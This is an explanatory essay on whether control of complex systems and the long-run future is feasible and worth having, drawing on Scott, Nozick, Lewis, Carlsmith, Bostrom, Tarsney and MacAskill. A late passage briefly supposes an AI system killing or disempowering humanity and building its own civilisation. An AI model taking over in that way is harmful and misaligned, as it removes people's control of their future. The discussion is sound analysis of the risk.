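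Hayek's argument is strongest against detailed instructions about who should make what and much weaker against general rules, which he supported. Prices also leave out some important facts. In the 1960s, for example, no price reflected the damage that refrigerators were doing to the ozone layer.

Control can also hide the condition of the system itself. Carpenter and colleagues explain that ecosystems usually fluctuate more as they approach a threshold, because they recover more slowly from each disturbance. In a simple model, a fraction $a$ of each deviation remains a year later and new shocks have a variance of 1. The total variance is then

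$$\frac{1}{1 - a^2}$$

As $a$ rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the variance rises from 1.3 to 5.3, which a manager could recognise as a warning. But if the manager cancels everything left over from the previous year, the variance stays at 1 and nothing appears wrong.

The manager can recover this information by recording the corrections, which would have to grow from half of each deviation to nine-tenths of it as the ecosystem weakened. Carpenter and colleagues' other concern about information is harder to address. A fishery that takes the same catch every year provides no evidence of how the stock would respond to a larger or smaller one.

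### Lost redundancy

The political scientist James Scott collected examples of damaging simplification in *Seeing Like a State* (1998). In one, foresters in late eighteenth-century Prussia and Saxony began to replace mixed woodland with rows of conifers of the same age and species, often Norway spruce. Officials could easily count the trees and predict how much timber they would yield.

The first generation of uniform trees grew very well, partly because it used soil that the old forest had built up. Later generations often did worse, and Scott cites an estimate that production fell by 20 to 30%. The trees were also more vulnerable to storms and pests. Cox quotes Scott's account of how foresters tried to replace what had been lost. They put up boxes for birds that had once nested in hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies for local schoolchildren to look after.

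A mixed forest spreads its risks. Suppose each species has a 10% chance of being wiped out by its own pest in the next decade. A forest with a single species has a 10% chance of losing every tree. A forest with ten equally common species and independent risks has the same expected loss, 10% of its trees, but its chance of losing them all is one in ten billion. Variety gives much less protection against a storm that fells all ten species alike.

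The decline Scott describes is relative to the unusually productive first generation of spruce, so later generations might still have produced more usable wood than the old forest. Planting spruce may therefore not have been a mistake for anyone who mainly wanted timber.

Managing for one goal can also protect variety if the goal depends on that variety. Cox's example is the US Endangered Species Act, which often aims to save one species in the hope that protecting its habitat will help many others. Biologists have argued for decades about how well this works. In the spruce forests, by contrast, the goal was timber, and the woodpeckers seemed irrelevant to it.

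### Lost local adaptation

Scott's main example of a planned rural society is Tanzania, where the government moved at least five million people into new villages between 1973 and 1976, often by force. Officials preferred orderly sites beside main roads. Many families ended up far from their fields or on land they didn't know how to farm. Scott uses the Greek word *mētis* for the practical knowledge people gain from long experience of a place, and he argues that resettlement made much of that knowledge useless.

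Food production fell, but a severe drought and a rise in oil prices came at the same time, so it is hard to say how much of the fall the villages caused. The new settlements made it easier to provide schools and clinics, but the policy took away people's choice of where to live, which would have been a loss even if harvests had improved.

A uniform rule causes losses when places differ. Suppose the best planting date varies between villages with a standard deviation of 10 days, and planting $d$ days too early or too late reduces the harvest by $0.1d^2$ per cent. If a ministry chooses the best single date for the whole country, the average loss is 10 per cent. If farmers choose for themselves and typically miss the best date by 5 days, they lose only 2.5 per cent. If they typically miss it by 15 days, they lose 22.5 per cent, and the ministry's date is better. Local control is better only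 if local people's errors are smaller than the differences between places.

Cox distinguishes two ways that management can fail. Managers may introduce something that doesn't suit local conditions, such as an irrigation scheme that clashes with farmers' customs, or they may remove a function the system relied on, as the German foresters did. He also warns that decentralisation isn't a complete remedy, because communities can get stuck treating symptoms and private companies can impose simplifications of their own.

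Scott thought the worst disasters occurred when officials had a simplified picture of society and great confidence in scientific planning, and the state was willing to use force and faced little organised resistance. He didn't conclude that all planning fails. A democratic government that adopts a uniform rule lacks at least some of the conditions he described, and people can complain before the damage becomes severe.

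### The case that control is an illusion

Helbing and Balietti object to controlling societies mostly for practical reasons. They say that forcing a complex system tends to be expensive if the system resists, and dangerous if it suddenly changes to another regime.

In *COVID-19 and the Futility of Control in the Modern World* (2020), Andrew Stirling and Ian Scoones claim that in the long run of human affairs, "control does not exist". In their view, the pandemic showed that experts, models and intrusive monitoring were far less effective than promised. Experts had said for decades that a pandemic was inevitable, yet governments were unprepared, and many of their first responses were ineffective or caused other problems. Stirling and Scoones think people should instead act with more "care", by which they mean working with diverse conditions, experimenting cautiously and learning through practice.

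Stirling and Scoones's conclusion depends on defining control very strictly, as achieving exactly the intended result and nothing else. By that standard, someone driving to work is not in control of the car, because the trip also burns fuel. They also accept that people can influence events, so they disagree less with supporters of control than their slogan suggests.

Some governments achieved a looser kind of control over the virus. New Zealand closed its borders and had no known community transmission for 102 days in 2020. It could not prevent every later outbreak, and its restrictions were costly, but it kept deaths low until most adults had been vaccinated. Stirling and Scoones wrote in the first months of the pandemic, before vaccines were available. Their criticism applies better to confident forecasts of the whole course of the pandemic than to every attempt to limit infections.

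### Smallpox and the ozone layer

When the World Health Organization stepped up its campaign against smallpox in 1967, the disease infected an estimated 10 to 15 million people a year. The last known natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. The campaign had determined an outcome in a system that included billions of people, many governments and several wars.

Smallpox was unusually suitable for eradication. The virus had no animal host, most patients had a recognisable rash, and one vaccination gave years of protection. Health workers could search for cases and vaccinate the people around each one instead of vaccinating everyone, so the global goal was rigid but the methods used local information. Once the virus was extinct in the wild, it could not return on its own, so governments could stop vaccinating, although laboratories still hold samples.

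The WHO had much less success with malaria. Its global eradication campaign began in 1955 and relied heavily on the insecticide DDT. The campaign freed several countries from the disease, but the WHO gave up the worldwide goal in 1969. Mosquitoes had evolved resistance to DDT, and some malaria parasites had become resistant to a leading drug. Funding and weak health services were also problems, so the two campaigns differed in more than biology.

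Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to limit CFCs and other chemicals that destroy ozone. They left engineers to find replacements instead of telling companies how to build refrigerators. Governments have since phased out about 99% of the substances the protocol controls, and a UN-backed scientific assessment in 2022 expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and 2066 over Antarctica.

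| Campaign | Target | Measurement | Adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | One virus | Visible cases | Very little |
| Ozone | A limited set of chemicals | Production records and air samples | Substitution and some illegal production |
| Malaria | Parasites spread by dozens of mosquito species | Many infections without symptoms | Resistance to insecticides and drugs |

The two successes had narrow, measurable targets, and the systems had few ways around the controls. In terms of requisite variety, the controllers had few disturbances to match. When some factories began producing a banned CFC again in the 2010s, scientists detected the emissions in the atmosphere and traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions then fell.

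Both successes had side effects. Many of the first replacements for CFCs were powerful greenhouse gases, which governments agreed to reduce in 2016. The end of smallpox vaccination left younger people more vulnerable to mpox, a related virus. These side effects are small compared with the benefits, and nothing like the collapse that Holling and Meffe describe.

These examples can't show how often tight control works, because smallpox and ozone are well known for having succeeded and Scott chose his cases because they failed. Comparing smallpox with malaria is more informative, since the same organisation pursued the same kind of goal in the same period.

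### When suppression does harm

Suppressing variation is most likely to do harm when other parts of the system depend on it. Gentle fires clear fuel, and people use price changes to judge what is scarce. Nothing people needed depended on smallpox. Managers often can't tell in advance whether a nuisance is useful, as the German foresters discovered, so they have good reason to try a policy on a small area first and wait long enough to see the effects. Tanzania moved millions of people within about three years, which left little time to learn from the first villages.

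It also matters whether control removes a disturbance or only changes when it occurs. Treating sewage more thoroughly keeps phosphorus out of a lake, whereas smoothing the discharge can turn many small fluctuations into fewer, slower ones. Bode's theorem applies to a controller that reacts to disturbances and sets no limit on reducing them at their source.

Incomplete suppression can be worse than none if what survives is the hardest to control. Insecticides kill susceptible mosquitoes and leave resistant ones, and firefighters put out milder fires but not the fiercest. A controller that can suppress all of the variation avoids this problem.

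When managers need variation, they can often set limits instead of a fixed target, as in partial control of chaotic systems. The limits have to lie well inside the real thresholds, and managers rarely know exactly where those are.

The best policy may also differ from place to place. Kreider and colleagues suggest that firefighters could keep suppressing fires near buildings while letting more of the gentle fires burn where that is safe. Land managers can also light fires in mild weather, which clears some of the fuel at a time they choose.

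## Whether control over the future is worth having

The damage in the German spruce forests and the Tanzanian villages came largely from ignorance. A controller that might be wrong has an *instrumental* reason for restraint. Variety helps a system correct errors and adapt to surprises, so the controller should be slow to remove it. This reason weakens as the controller learns more. A second reason concerns *value*. If people ought to direct their own lives, a controller can wrong them even when its plans work perfectly.

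### A controller that never errs

Suppose a city has an employment office that always knows which job would suit each resident best. Anna wants to be a vet. The office knows that she would be happier as a surveyor, so it secretly arranges for every veterinary college to reject her and for a surveying firm to offer her a post. Beth considers both careers and chooses surveying. The two women do the same work equally well and enjoy it equally. Many people would say that the office has wronged Anna, and if so, the reason can't be that it misjudged which job would suit her.

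That reaction might only be distrust carried over from real offices, which make mistakes and abuse secret powers. One way to check is to change the story so that the office explains its methods and Anna agrees in advance to accept its decision. Most of the objection then disappears, although the office is no more accurate than before. The first version seems wrong because somebody overruled Anna without her knowledge.

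In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick used a similar test. His "experience machine" would give people any experiences they liked while they floated in a tank. He also imagined a "result machine", which would produce in the real world whatever results its user would have produced. He thought the result machine would still leave something out, because people want to live their own lives rather than have a machine do it for them.

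A hedonist, who holds that only pleasure and pain matter, would deny that Anna has lost anything, and her story can't refute that view. But anyone who thinks the office wronged her already accepts a value reason for restraint and only has to decide how much weight it has.

### Help that leaves people in charge

In *Free to Optimize* (2009), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky considers help from an agent far more capable than the people it helps. He imagines such an AI whose goal is for a certain person to end up with at least $1,000,000. It predicts that they will earn $999,750 on their own, so it gives them $250 and leaves.

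On one view the person made 99.975% of the money, but on another they made no difference to the total, because the AI would have given them the full million if it had predicted they would do nothing. The table compares the AI's policy of topping up with two fixed gifts.

| Policy | Total if the person does nothing | Total if the person works | Difference that work makes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top up to $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
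| Give $250 regardless | $250 | $1,000,000 | $999,750 |
| Give $1,000,000 regardless | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 | $999,750 |

The largest gift leaves the person with as much control as the smallest. In terms of causal specificity, if the person is equally likely to work or not, their choice carries one bit of information about the total under either fixed gift and none under the top-up.

A critic in Yudkowsky's dialogue complains that this makes the value of help depend on the helper's private reasoning, since someone who works receives the same $250 under the first two policies. Yudkowsky accepts this and says that people sometimes care about how they reach an outcome as well as the outcome itself. One of his readers suggested a simpler answer, that the value depends on what the helper would have done if the person had worked less. That seems right, because two helpers who reason quite differently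 leave a person equally free if they would respond in the same way to everything the person might do.

Yudkowsky limits the point to certain goals. He says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or an AI found the cure. The same goes for smallpox, since few people want to play a personal part in avoiding it.

Strong help can also reduce motivation, as it does for some children of very rich parents, who could achieve things but don't need to. Pretending that no help will come is a poor remedy, because people want to actually steer their lives, not just believe that they do.

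Yudkowsky's tentative solution is for the powerful agent to improve the background rules and then leave people alone. People pray to gods for exceptions, but they treat gravity as fixed, so engineers learn how it works and design around it. Judges who follow precedent make the law similarly predictable, which lets people sign contracts knowing the consequences. Yudkowsky adds that modern legal systems largely lack this predictability because nobody can know all their rules.

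Some useful rules may be too complicated to work automatically, as gravity does. One reader pointed out that the improvements people want, such as fewer cruel accidents, concern things that no simple physical law describes. Applying such rules might therefore take an intelligent judge, and people would again have to plead with a god.

An agent with enough foresight can also control individual outcomes by setting rules. Suppose it can predict what everyone will do under each of a million sets of rules, and it picks the set under which Anna becomes a surveyor. It has chosen her career as surely as the employment office did. Setting rules is a form of restraint only if the agent ignores such details when it chooses them. For example, it could consider how often people find work they like, but not who does which job. This comes close to controlling the odds instead of the outcomes.

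### States that nobody can aim at

The Norwegian social theorist Jon Elster argued in *Sour Grapes* (1983) that some states are *essentially by-products*, meaning that people can reach them only while aiming at something else. Someone who tries to be spontaneous is not spontaneous, and trying to fall asleep tends to keep a person awake. Alexis de Tocqueville had praised American juries for educating the citizens who served on them. Elster argued that jury service educates jurors only because they believe they are there to reach a just verdict. If a court existed purely to educate its jurors, they would have no reason to take the case seriously.

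If this applied to everything that people value in a city or a culture, no controller could produce those things, however much it knew. But Elster's argument mainly concerns people who try to bring about a state in themselves, and he accepted that indirect methods often work. An insomniac, for example, can go for a long run to help bring on sleep. Other people have even more scope to bring about such a state. A good host can seat guests so that they will enjoy talking to one another, and their conversation is no less spontaneous because the host hoped for it.

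A controller can't dictate the content of such a state, though. A council can close a street to cars and put out benches, and an impromptu party may follow, but it can't order the residents to hold an impromptu party at six o'clock on Saturday. With perfect foresight, it might place the benches so that this party happened at that time. Whether the party was spontaneous would then depend on what the word means, since the guests would have acted on impulse but the council would have determined those impulses. Elster's argument therefore gives a controller a practical reason to work by setting conditions, but it doesn't show that a sufficiently skilful controller would fail to dictate the result.

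### Designing and filtering

Nozick distinguished two ways of arriving at a good society. With a *design device*, people work out a description of the society and then build it. With a *filter device*, they start with many candidates and eliminate the worse ones. He thought filtering suits people who don't know exactly what they want, and gave evolution as an example of a filter. He proposed a framework in which people could found any community they liked and join or leave as they wished, so communities that nobody wanted would empty.

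A toy calculation shows the attraction of trying several communities rather than picking one in advance. Suppose possible communities vary evenly in quality from 0 to 100 and nobody can tell beforehand which are good. A designer who picks one gets 50 on average. If people try nine and keep the best, they get 90 on average. However, this method requires some people to live in the eight that fail.

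This part of the argument is instrumental, because a designer who knew every community's quality would not need a filter. Nozick also listed dozens of very different people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and doubted that any one kind of life could be best for all of them. An infallible designer could meet this objection by giving each person a different community, but could not make membership voluntary without letting people refuse. The remaining reason to limit the designer's control is therefore the value of voluntary membership itself.

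Filters also select for whatever makes candidates survive, which may not be what anyone admires. If people leave towns mainly because of high rents, the towns that last will be the cheap ones. Children don't choose where they grow up, and adults with little money may be unable to leave, so the towns that last may not reflect what these people want.

### Losing the means of moral correction

A controller might be very good at getting what it wants and still want the wrong things. Steven Kaas and Steve Rayhawk raised this problem in a 2014 essay on steering the future. They use *steering process* to mean anything that pushes the future in some direction and adapts as conditions change. Such a process need not be deliberate, so the term covers the rise and fall of firms and the historical selection of ideas as well as governments. People's decisions now affect which of these processes will be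 powerful later.

The danger, they argue, is that people don't recognise all of them. They compare this to the losses that often follow when an engineered substitute replaces part of an ecosystem. A project to steer the future by a moral vision may likewise destroy the processes that produced that vision and kept it correct.

The committee that began Britain's campaign against the slave trade in 1787 consisted mostly of Quakers, members of a dissenting sect, and relied on pamphlets, petitions and the testimony of formerly enslaved people such as Olaudah Equiano. A government that had set out in 1750 to perfect the morals of its day might well have started by suppressing dissenting sects and troublesome pamphlets. It would have thought this an improvement, and later generations would have been poorly placed to recognize the mistake.

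Such a project could look good at first. Suppose each generation finds and corrects 20% of the errors remaining in its morality. A reformer corrects half of them immediately, but by methods that stop anyone from finding more.

| Generations later | Errors left without the reform | Errors left with it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 51% | 50% |
| 4 | 41% | 50% |
| 10 | 11% | 50% |

The calculation assumes that the old processes mostly correct errors. Some, such as war propaganda, introduce errors, and a society that preserved every process that had shaped its morals would preserve those too. The argument therefore supports finding out what a process does before removing it, and Kaas and Rayhawk use it this way.

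They propose to look for hidden steering processes mathematically, by splitting the state of the world into a part that steers, $s$, and a part that is steered, $w$, each of which partly affects the other:

$$\dot{s} = f(s, w), \qquad \dot{w} = g(s, w)$$

A thermostat and a room fit this pattern easily, but a society can be split in an overwhelming number of ways. Even 20 on-off variables can be divided into two groups in 524,287 ways, and a steering process such as "the market success of firms" is spread across people, contracts and buildings rather than forming a tidy group. Readers of the essay objected that its method was too abstract to use, and that social scientists struggle to isolate the factors behind moral behaviour even in laboratories. The warning is sound without the method, but by itself it gives reformers little guidance on which institutions to protect, beyond obvious candidates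 such as a free press.

The argument is still instrumental, because a controller with perfect moral knowledge could ignore it. But a controller can't test its morality the way it can check its predictions against events. If it had destroyed the sources of moral criticism, it might believe itself infallible because nobody was left to disagree.

### Designing one's successors

C. S. Lewis took this worry to its limit in *The Abolition of Man* (1943). He argued that what people call humanity's power over nature is really the power of some people over others, especially of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined a generation that learns to shape human nature completely, in which a few hundred "conditioners" decide what everyone afterwards will value. Later generations may have marvellous machines, but the conditioners have already decided how people will use those machines.

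Parents and teachers have always tried to shape the young. Lewis thought they differed from the conditioners because they were bound by the morality they taught. He called this morality the *Tao* and believed it was objective and shared by all cultures. His example is a Roman father who tells his son that it is sweet and fitting to die for one's country. If the father believes it, he is passing on what he takes to be true. If he only thinks it useful for sons to believe it, he is treating the boy as a farmer treats poultry. Lewis argued that the conditioners are all in the second position, because they must decide which conscience to create and so can't consult conscience about it.

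The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses Lewis at length in *Otherness and control in the age of AGI* (2024), an essay series prompted by the debate over how to give AI systems good values. In one essay, *On the abolition of man*, he objects that Lewis's reasoning would make nearly everyone a tyrant if no objective morality exists. A small child has no settled values to consult, so a parent who teaches kindness is partly creating the person who will later approve of it. People also change one another's deepest values through friendship, art and argument.

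Carlsmith also thinks that Lewis confuses creating a person with altering one. Suppose somebody can create either Alice, who cares only about making paperclips, or Bob, who loves joy and beauty. Choosing Bob is different from breaking into Alice's house and rewiring her brain. Being chosen for his values doesn't make Bob less free, either. He can think for as long as he likes and act on what he cares about, just as he could if chance had produced him with the same mind. Carlsmith therefore thinks that one generation can have more freedom without leaving the next with less.

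This is a good reply to the claim that the last generation would be slaves, but a weaker argument that the conditioners would do nothing wrong. Much of what Lewis feared was schooling and propaganda, which work on children who already exist, so the distinction between Alice and Bob doesn't apply to it. A person can also be free while someone else has far too much power. In Carlsmith's own example, a dictator fills the future with happy, loyal copies of himself. Each copy might be as free as Bob, yet Carlsmith regards this as a plausible case of tyranny over the future.

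He has a better answer to the remark about duty. People who could rewrite their values would still have values when deciding whether to do so. If they were asked to love cruelty instead of joy, they could refuse because of what cruelty would do to the joy they now love. They would be judging their values by those same values, but people already do that when they examine their consciences.

### When shaping values is domination

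Carlsmith offers no complete theory of legitimate influence, but he draws several useful distinctions. Consent, understanding, and the freedom to walk away all matter, and so does the method. He would happily let someone try to change his moral views with a thought experiment, but would object strongly if they adjusted his neurons, even if both methods led him to the same conclusion. He thinks the same objection may apply to training AI systems whose interests count morally, because developers train them by repeatedly altering their internal workings.

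The reason for changing someone's values also matters. Carlsmith imagines a Nazi about to murder five children, and a bystander whose only weapon is a dart that would permanently make the Nazi kind. Carlsmith thinks the bystander may fire it, because most people would accept shooting the Nazi dead. The justification is that the Nazi is about to commit murder, not that his values are different, so it would not extend to using the dart on a harmless neighbour with an odd hobby.

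In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith describes kind, law-abiding neighbours who spend all their spare money on paperclips and stack the boxes in their gardens. A liberal society leaves them alone, as it does stamp collectors. He calls the wish to interfere with them a *meddling preference*, because it concerns what other people do with things that are properly theirs.

Carlsmith then supposes that the group works harder than everyone else and comes to own most of the world's resources without breaking any rules. Everyone else keeps a large, secure share, but most of the future goes into paperclips. He thinks this would be a catastrophic waste, but he still distinguishes competing with such people from fighting off an invader, and from becoming the aggressor to stop them.

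These standards work best between people who already exist and can refuse. Nobody can ask the unborn for consent, and respect for property doesn't determine who should own things that nobody has claimed. For choices about future people, Carlsmith falls back on procedure. He wants civilisation to become much wiser before it makes any irrevocable choice, and to make such choices fairly and inclusively. Some philosophers use the term *viatopia* for a good intermediate state from which civilisation could do this.

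### The case for steering

Real competition could have the same result as the paperclip lovers. In "The Future of Human Evolution" (2004), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that evolution has no built-in tendency to preserve what people value. Humour, music, play and perhaps consciousness spread because they once helped their owners to survive and reproduce, or at least did not hinder them much. Those conditions may change. Bostrom imagined human-like minds that run on computers and can copy themselves, so that the most productive kinds multiply quickly. The winners might work without rest or pleasure. They might even outsource so many of their mental functions to specialised programs that nobody conscious remained.

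A small advantage is enough. Suppose 99% of a population enjoys festivals and grows by 2% a year, while 1% works through them and grows by 3%. The smaller group's share rises as follows.

| Years later | Share that never celebrates |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 471 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.4% |

Nobody chose this result, but it would make the population less varied, just as an overconfident planner's decisions might.

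The table shows shares, but the number of festival-goers is still increasing. If land and energy were unlimited, the newcomers would not have harmed them. The loss becomes serious when resources run short and the faster-growing group displaces the slower one. The loss also depends on festivals remaining a handicap for centuries, though in practice they might help people cooperate.

Bostrom's remedy was global coordination. He thought that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single decision-making power at the highest level, could reliably control evolution, because any group that restrained itself alone would be outcompeted by the others. A singleton could be a dictatorship or a democratic world government. It could also work by changing incentives. In the example, a tax that reduced the harder-working group's growth by one percentage point would hold the shares steady while leaving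 everyone free to celebrate or not.

But a body strong enough to prevent harmful competition anywhere could also prevent dissent. It would face the danger that Kaas and Rayhawk describe, with no rival society to reveal its errors. Bostrom's argument shows that leaving the future unsteered is risky, but it doesn't show that a singleton would be safer.

More generally, Carlsmith argues that anyone who declines to influence the future leaves it to chance, natural selection and the people who still try to influence it. Those people have no better claim to decide, and nature has produced dementia and parasitic wasps as well as everything people love. He concedes that impersonal forces have one advantage, which is that they can't dominate anyone. If a storm had delayed Anna's application, she would have lost the same career, but nobody would have overruled her.

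That advantage counts for little when the alternative is death. Smallpox killed an estimated 300 million people in the twentieth century. If the World Health Organization had left the virus alone out of respect for unplanned processes, millions more people would have died, even though the organization would not have been a tyrant. Its restraint would not have protected anyone's authorship of their life either, because a child who dies at three never gets to choose how to live. The value reason therefore counts against running people's lives for them, but it sometimes supports intervening to remove things that would kill them before they could make their own choices.

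### Complexity for its own sake

Some defenders of self-organising systems seem to value complexity itself and not just what it makes possible. The Atlantic slave trade is a test of that view because it was both complex and terrible. It linked African brokers, European shipbuilders, insurers, bankers and American planters, and nobody designed it as a whole. It was also resilient. After Britain banned its own subjects from the trade in 1807 and began patrolling the African coast, traders sailed under other flags and used faster ships. The trade would rank highly on most measures of variety and adaptation, and ending it made the world simpler in some respects.

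Someone could reply that the slave trade's complexity had a little value, which the suffering vastly outweighed, and no example can rule this out. But that would mean abolitionists had some slight reason to regret the loss of such intricate arrangements for selling people, which is hard to believe. Historians do value knowing how the trade worked, but they can keep that knowledge in archives.

Malaria parasites are a less painful case. They pass through several forms in two hosts and evade the immune system by switching between dozens of variants of a surface protein. A biologist might regret their extinction. The regret would probably fade if laboratories kept samples and a full description, which suggests the biologist values understanding or beauty rather than the parasites' continued activity in people's blood.

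Species and languages are harder cases than slavery and malaria. Many people think the extinction of a harmless beetle would be bad even if nobody had ever enjoyed or studied it, and the earlier examples don't show that they are mistaken. But they may value the beetle because it is alive or because it is the product of a long history, since few would feel the same about losing an equally intricate pattern of random numbers.

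Valuing complexity for its own sake can also lead to more control. Suppose a government admires a remote valley for its eleven dialects and elaborate customs, and preserves them by refusing to build a road and forbidding the young to leave. The valley would stay varied, but its people would no longer be free to choose how they live.

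## Whether present choices can fix the long-run future

Arguments about who may decide the distant future matter in practice only if somebody can decide it. Most effects seem to fade, like the mediator's success in ending a civil war. The objection that the effects of almost everything people do now will fade too is known as *washing out*. The usual reply is that a few events could permanently settle some features of the future, and that one of them might happen this century.

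### How fast effects fade

Suppose a country writes a right to privacy into its constitution. Each year there is a 0.1% chance of a revolution, a conquest or some other event after which it no longer matters whether anyone wrote the clause. The chance that the clause still makes a difference after $t$ years is $e^{-0.001t}$, which is about 37% after 1,000 years and 0.005% after 10,000. On average, the clause makes a difference for 1,000 years, even if the country lasts much longer.

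Now suppose there is also a 1% chance that the country has become so stable that nothing will ever override the clause.

| Years later | Chance of a difference, if effects always fade | Chance of a difference, with a 1% chance of permanence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | practically zero | 1% |

The extra 1% makes little difference over the first thousand years. But if the country lasts a million years, it adds 10,000 years of expected effect to the 990 from the ordinary case. It outweighs the ordinary case if the country lasts more than about 100,000 years.

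### Tarsney's model

*Longtermism* is the view that what people ought to do now depends mainly on how their actions might affect the far future. *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* (Tarsney 2023) tests it with a model of this kind, in which people try to put the world into a better state that will then last. The benefit ends once the world would have reached that state anyway. If the country would have adopted its privacy clause 20 years later, adopting it now gains only 20 years. Tarsney uses a single rate, $r$, for all the events that would make the original action irrelevant.

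In Tarsney's main example, a charity can spend $1 million on public health, which it expects would add 10,000 years of healthy life, or on reducing the risk that humanity dies out within the next thousand years. Tarsney assumes that if everyone on Earth worked only on reducing this risk for the whole thousand years, they would raise the chance of survival by one percentage point. The charity's money buys about two trillionths of that work, so it raises the chance by $p = 2 \times 10^{-14}$.

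If humanity stays on Earth and its existence is worth $v$ = 6 billion years of healthy life per year, the expected benefit after the first thousand years is

$$p\,v\int_0^{T} e^{-rt}\,dt = p\,v\,\frac{1 - e^{-rT}}{r}$$

where $T$ is 500 million years, a low estimate of how long the Earth will remain habitable. With $r$ at 0.1% a year, the benefit is 0.12 years of healthy life, far less than 10,000. To match the public health programme, overriding events would have to be so rare that only one came every 83 million years or so.

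The result depends heavily on the assumptions. Tarsney chose a very pessimistic value of $p$. If the money instead buys a one in ten billion reduction in risk, and the future population enjoys a hundred times as much well-being as today's, $r$ can be as high as 0.6% a year. If people settle other stars, the value at stake grows roughly with the cube of time. Even with the pessimistic $p$, $r$ then only has to be below about 0.0135% a year. Over part of the range in that model, dividing $r$ by ten multiplies the benefit by about ten thousand.

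Nobody knows $r$, and Tarsney points out that this uncertainty favours long-lasting effects. In the constitutional example, a clause that still mattered after 10,000 years would almost certainly be one of the permanent ones. The rate at which effects fade therefore appears to fall over time, even if it is constant in each possible case.

Washing out could happen because people lack the power to make a lasting difference, or because they have the power and don't know how to use it. Tarsney thinks ignorance is the more plausible obstacle. He imagines someone with ordinary abilities who knows the true odds of every result of every possible action. That person could write a book of instructions for the most important people in the world, with enough new theorems and correct predictions to persuade them to obey. The example is a good reason to think that people lack knowledge more than power,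 but it doesn't help real controllers, who could never gather so much information.

It is hard to make a difference that both lasts and matters, though permanence alone is easy to achieve. As Tarsney says, anyone who buries a corrosion-resistant object deep enough can be fairly confident that it will still be there in a million years.

### Reliance on small probabilities

Tarsney then asks how much confidence in a stable, expanding civilisation the charity would need. He supposes a one in a thousand chance that humanity settles other stars and, if it does, a one in a thousand chance that overriding events occur less than once in a million years. Even at these odds, reducing the risk of extinction is about 47 times as valuable as the public health programme. But nearly all of that value depends on this one in a million future occurring and the charity's money making the difference in it, which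 has a combined probability of about $2 \times 10^{-20}$.

Critics call it *fanaticism* to let such probabilities decide what to do. Someone who always followed expected value could lose their savings to a stranger who promised an astronomical reward, because a large enough reward outweighs any amount of doubt. The estimates also rest on almost no evidence. Nobody can tell a probability of $10^{-20}$ from one of $10^{-23}$, yet dividing Tarsney's figure by a thousand would make public health the better choice.

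Ignoring small probabilities causes trouble too. If a million factory owners each ignore a one in ten million chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is nearly 10%. Tarsney measures how far a choice relies on extremes by gradually removing the best and worst possible outcomes until the preferred option changes. On pessimistic assumptions, the advantage of reducing extinction risk might disappear after removing outcomes with a total probability of $10^{-18}$ or less. On optimistic assumptions, outcomes with a total probability of $10^{-8}$ or more might have to be removed. He thinks it is unsettled whether either figure should worry anyone.

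The probability of success is so small largely because the calculation considers a single donor. A 1% chance of a permanent state is not tiny, and if governments acting together had a 1% chance of changing which permanent state occurred, their overall chance of success would be one in 10,000. People routinely insure their homes against risks of that size. The fanaticism objection is therefore much stronger against one charity's calculation than against a treaty between major powers.

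### Predicting where a system will settle

A permanent state would also make forecasting easier. If a ball is rolling over hilly ground and will end up in one of two valleys, a forecaster only needs to predict which valley it will enter, not every bounce. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill compares history to a roulette wheel, on which the ball moves unpredictably for a while but always comes to rest in a slot.

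An effect that would otherwise fade can become permanent if the system settles soon enough. Suppose effects fade at a rate $r$ and the system settles at a rate $q$, both per year. The share of the original effect that remains when the system settles is, on average,

$$\frac{q}{q + r}$$

With $r$ at 0.1%, the share of an effect that becomes permanent is 91% if $q$ is 1%, and 9% if $q$ is 0.01%. The essay *How can we influence the long-term future?* guesses that, if humanity survives, there is less than a 50% chance of reaching a steady state within 1,000 years. At a constant rate, that means $q$ is below about 0.07%, so at most 41% of an effect would become permanent. If political values fade faster, at 1% a year, at most about 6% would. Even 6% of a permanent effect could matter more than everything that happens before the system settles.

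It is easy to predict where a ball deep inside one of two valleys will settle, but a small push won't move it to the other. On the ridge between them, a small push can decide where the ball ends up, but predicting the result requires knowing its position very accurately. In some chaotic systems, the boundary between outcomes is so intricate that even much better measurements barely improve the forecast. People may therefore find it hardest to predict the effects of their actions when they have the most influence over the long run.

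### Extinction as a permanent state

Extinction is the clearest example of a state whose long-run effects can be predicted without detailed simulation. If humanity goes extinct, a forecaster needs no theory of politics to predict that there will be no human elections in the year 100,000. Many longtermists have concluded that preventing extinction is the only reliable way to affect the distant future.

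MacAskill doubts that human extinction is exceptional, because another civilisation might replace humanity. If people died out and most other mammals survived, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation. Even if none did, he thinks there is around a 50% chance that aliens would settle this part of the universe. If both chances are 50%, there is a 25% chance that nobody would replace humanity. If the replacements would be as good as people on average, preventing extinction would do 75% less good in the long run than it first seems.

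These probabilities are guesses. Tarsney cites an analysis in which plausible estimates of how often intelligent civilisations arise span more than 200 orders of magnitude, so a figure of 50% for aliens has little evidence to support it. He also thinks replacements for humanity would arise no more than once in a million years. A replacement civilisation would not help the people who had died, and a delay of a million years, though small compared with the remaining life of the Earth, would matter to someone who cares mainly about the next few hundred thousand years.

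MacAskill's argument about AI is stronger. An AI system that killed or disempowered everyone would probably build its own civilisation. Someone who thinks that only the *existence* of a civilisation has predictable long-run effects would therefore have no long-run reason to prevent the takeover. Most people who fear such a takeover think the AI's civilisation would be worse than a human one. So they already accept that an event this century could affect how good the distant future is, as well as whether a civilisation exists.

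### The meaning of lock-in

According to the definition in *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023), a feature of the world becomes locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome was notably uncertain beforehand and far fewer outcomes remain likely afterwards. For example, if four ideologies are equally likely to dominate the future before a war, and after it one has a 97% chance and the other three have 1% each, the uncertainty falls from 2 bits to about 0.24.

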